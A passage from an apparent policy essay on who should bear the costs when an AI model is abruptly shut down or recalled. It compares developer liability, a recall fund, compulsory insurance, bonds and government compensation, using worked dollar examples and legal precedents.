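Developers' disclaimers are therefore better justified than they may seem. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to establish, through contracts and customers' expectations, that they may restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that already fears losing customers to competitors would hesitate longer to do so if it also expected 100 lawsuits. But Anthropic's clause protects a suspension made because of higher costs just as well as one made to prevent an attack.

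Compensation has the opposite effect on an adopter that runs its own copy, because that adopter decides whether to stop it. Suppose stopping the copy would cost the adopter $215,000, and it would bear 10% of any harm. It will stop the copy only if the expected harm exceeds $2.15 million. If a fund pays 80% of that cost, the threshold drops to $430,000, much closer to the right threshold of $215,000, where the expected harm equals the full cost of stopping.

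Somebody has to report a fault before anyone can stop the system, and who pays for the shutdown affects whether they will. Suppose the insurer notices a fault in M and thinks there is an even chance that reporting it will lead to an abrupt stop. Reporting costs the insurer $107,500 on average if it bears its own losses, $21,500 with the fund, and nothing if the developer pays. If one of the developer's engineers finds the fault first, reporting it costs the developer $11.5 million on average under the developer-pays rule, compared with $750,000 under today's contracts. Each rule gives somebody a reason to keep quiet, but a fund could reduce the problem by covering all the losses of the first adopter to report a serious fault, and by charging a developer more if it knew of the fault and didn't report it.

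Generous compensation does the most harm by discouraging preparation. After the initial work, the insurer's fallback costs $16,000 a year to test, and it cuts the loss in an abrupt stop from $215,000 to $12,000.

| Rule | What the fallback saves the insurer if M stops | Yearly chance of a stop above which it is worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter pays | $203,000 | 8% |
| Fund pays 80% of the actual loss | $40,600 | 39% |
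| Developer pays the whole loss | $0 | Never worth it |
| Fund pays a fixed $12,000 | $203,000 | 8% |

The fixed payment works better because the insurer gets the same amount whether or not it has prepared, so it keeps all the savings from a good fallback and bears the extra loss if it has none. The payment equals what a prepared insurer would lose, so in this example a careful adopter loses nothing from the stop itself.

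If all 100 adopters had fallbacks, an abrupt stop would cost $2.7 million instead of $23 million. It would then be worth stopping M for a danger less than an eighth as large. This lower threshold mostly benefits the people M might harm, so no adopter counts that benefit when deciding whether a fallback is worth $16,000 a year. An insurer may reasonably gamble that M will keep running, but a hospital or water company that does so puts other people at risk. This is a good reason to require such organisations to have fallbacks, and perhaps to help the smaller ones pay for them.

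### Liability by control

Buytaert defended open weights on the principle that responsibility follows control. The same principle could decide who pays for a shutdown. The developer would pay for flaws it could have prevented, the government for an unjustified order, and the adopter for having no fallback. Perez thinks that designing any law on stopping AI includes assigning responsibility for when a stop fails, comes too late or is wrongful, and finds that the United States has not assigned it.

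Dividing the loss from the June shutdown would be hard in practice. Anthropic controlled Fable 5's safeguards and refused the first request to take the model down, the government chose to exclude every foreigner, and adopters decided how much work to give a model that was three days old. A court would have to decide each party's share using evidence that the government has kept secret, and the legal fees could easily exceed what an adopter like the insurer had lost.

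A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Parliaments could make a developer's disclaimer unenforceable when the developer stops a model without notice for commercial reasons, or when it knew about the fault and hid it. In the commercial case, it would be fair for the developer to pay only the costs caused by the lack of notice, not the cost of replacing the model, because adopters have to expect that models will be retired. For the insurer, that is at most $215,000 minus $39,000, or $176,000. The developer could avoid this cost entirely by giving notice, so the rule would not discourage a stop for safety.

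### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance is common where an accident could cost more than the company responsible can pay. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The scheme compensates members of the public harmed by an accident, but not factories that can no longer buy the plant's electricity.

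An AI version could follow the same division and exclude adopters' interruption losses. Compulsory cover for harm to outsiders would raise the developer's share of the harm, which is usually too low, judging by the first table. An insurer might also ask for evidence that the developer can stop its model, much as a fire insurer asks about sprinklers.

Insuring against the interruption itself is harder because every company that depends on M would claim at once, whereas a fire insurer can expect its claims to be spread over many years. Insurers would have to charge premiums high enough to build a large reserve, or set low limits on their policies. Many small policies from different insurers would not solve this if they all covered the same model.

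A bond is money that a company sets aside in advance for a particular duty. US law requires a coal company to post one before it begins mining, so that the state can restore the land if the company goes bankrupt. An AI developer could post a bond to pay for an orderly shutdown, for instance to keep a model running for hospitals for 60 days after a bankruptcy or to staff a help line after a recall. If the model had to stop immediately for safety, money to keep it running would be useless, but the bond could still fund the help line. A large bond would also favour the richest developers over newer ones, so the amount should depend on how many safety-critical adopters a model has.

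### A recall fund

A fund can pay adopters quickly because nobody has to prove fault first. The main difficulty is the price. If there is a 2% chance each year that M stops abruptly, reimbursing 80% of the insurer's loss costs $3,440 a year on average. The insurer pays $2,800 for the model, so financing the fund through a levy on the model's price would more than double that price. Customers with good fallbacks would also subsidise those without.

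A fixed payment of $12,000 would cost only $240 a year, or about 9% of the price. The payment would have to vary with an adopter's size and type of work, since $12,000 is trivial for a bank but a windfall for a hobbyist. The fund could publish the payment bands in advance and pay out only for models that adopters had listed in an inventory, which would reward them for keeping the records that a recall needs anyway.

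A fund also has to decide which shutdowns to cover. If it paid whenever a developer withdrew a model, developers could use it to finance ordinary retirements. If it paid only after an official order, developers would have a reason to wait for one, even when stopping earlier might be safer. The fund could cover a voluntary shutdown if an independent body agreed afterwards that the developer had reasonable grounds, even if the suspected flaw turned out to be harmless. Developers would still run a small risk of having to pay for an unjustified shutdown, but they wouldn't be penalized for reasonable caution.

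### When the government orders the stop

Governments usually don't pay for such losses. In October 1917 the US government requisitioned all the steel plate that one company would produce in 1918, and a customer named Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Fable 5's customers were in an even weaker position, because the government only restricted supply of the model rather than taking it, and their contracts allowed Anthropic to suspend it.

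Adopters also can't count on compensation from the company whose accident led to the order. BP set up a $100 million fund in 2010 for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the drilling moratorium after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But a federal judge ruled in 2016 that BP was not liable for other businesses' losses from the moratorium, because the government, rather than the oil, had stopped them from working.

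The argument for public payment is that an official who orders a shutdown otherwise has little reason to consider its cost. An agency that had to pay adopters $21.5 million might have asked whether a narrower order would be enough. But it might also hesitate in a real emergency, and the delay could cost far more. Agencies also don't respond to bills as companies do, because the money comes from taxpayers. It would be safer to pay from a central budget and make the agency publish the amount, so that the legislature can see the cost but the official's budget doesn't depend on it.

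US policy on bird flu suggests conditions for compensating adopters when an AI system is shut down. When the disease reaches a farm, the agriculture department pays the owner for birds it orders destroyed, but not for those that have already died, so the owner gains by reporting early. Since the end of 2024, farms that have had an outbreak must generally also pass a check on their precautions before the department will pay them again. A scheme for AI could likewise pay adopters that reported problems promptly and had a fallback, if neither they nor the developer was at fault.

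If the developer was at fault, the government could pay adopters first and recover the money from the developer. Foreign adopters would be harder to compensate. The Huawei programme paid American carriers, and Congress would be unlikely to pay Canadian power companies. Allied governments could agree to compensate their own adopters and settle the costs among themselves, but the G7 has not yet agreed on who should have access.

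### Developers that publish weights

Nearly all these arrangements rely on the developer earning money from its customers and being able to find them. A developer that publishes weights may not be able to do either. If it had to reimburse everyone who stopped using M, it would owe an unknown sum to an unknown number of people, most of whom had paid it nothing. Small developers would probably stop publishing weights, and large ones would probably avoid admitting that a published model had a serious flaw.

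The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the product, including those in the free software. If the triage company had used a model from a volunteer project, an injured patient would claim against the company, not the volunteers. It is less clear whether a company like Meta or OpenAI acts commercially when it gives weights away to attract programmers to its other products, and no court has decided this under the directive.

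It makes sense to ask companies that earn money from open models to help pay for shutdowns. A cloud company that rents out M by the hour, or a software firm that sells a product built on it, can usually stop its own copies. These companies could contribute to a fund in proportion to their income from open models, and their adopters could claim from it. The hospital group that downloaded M for its own use could join for a modest fee. Someone running M at home would not contribute to the fund or receive money from it.

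The original developer can still reasonably be held responsible for warning users. It costs almost nothing to post a notice, write to registered users and publish a corrected version, and the developer usually understands the flaw best. It also has less reason to delay than a developer that hosts its own model, because it doesn't lose much revenue when people stop using a free one. Fear of being sued could still make it delay, and a law could help by preventing courts from treating a timely warning as an admission of fault.

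Nobody should pay holders to delete their copies, because a holder can take the money and keep the file. Paying for a replacement is more useful. If the fund helps the hospital group install and test a corrected version, it can check that a hospital is using a safe system. People who want M because of its flaw will not apply, whatever the fund offers. The only spending that helps in their case is the developer's spending on testing before it publishes the weights.
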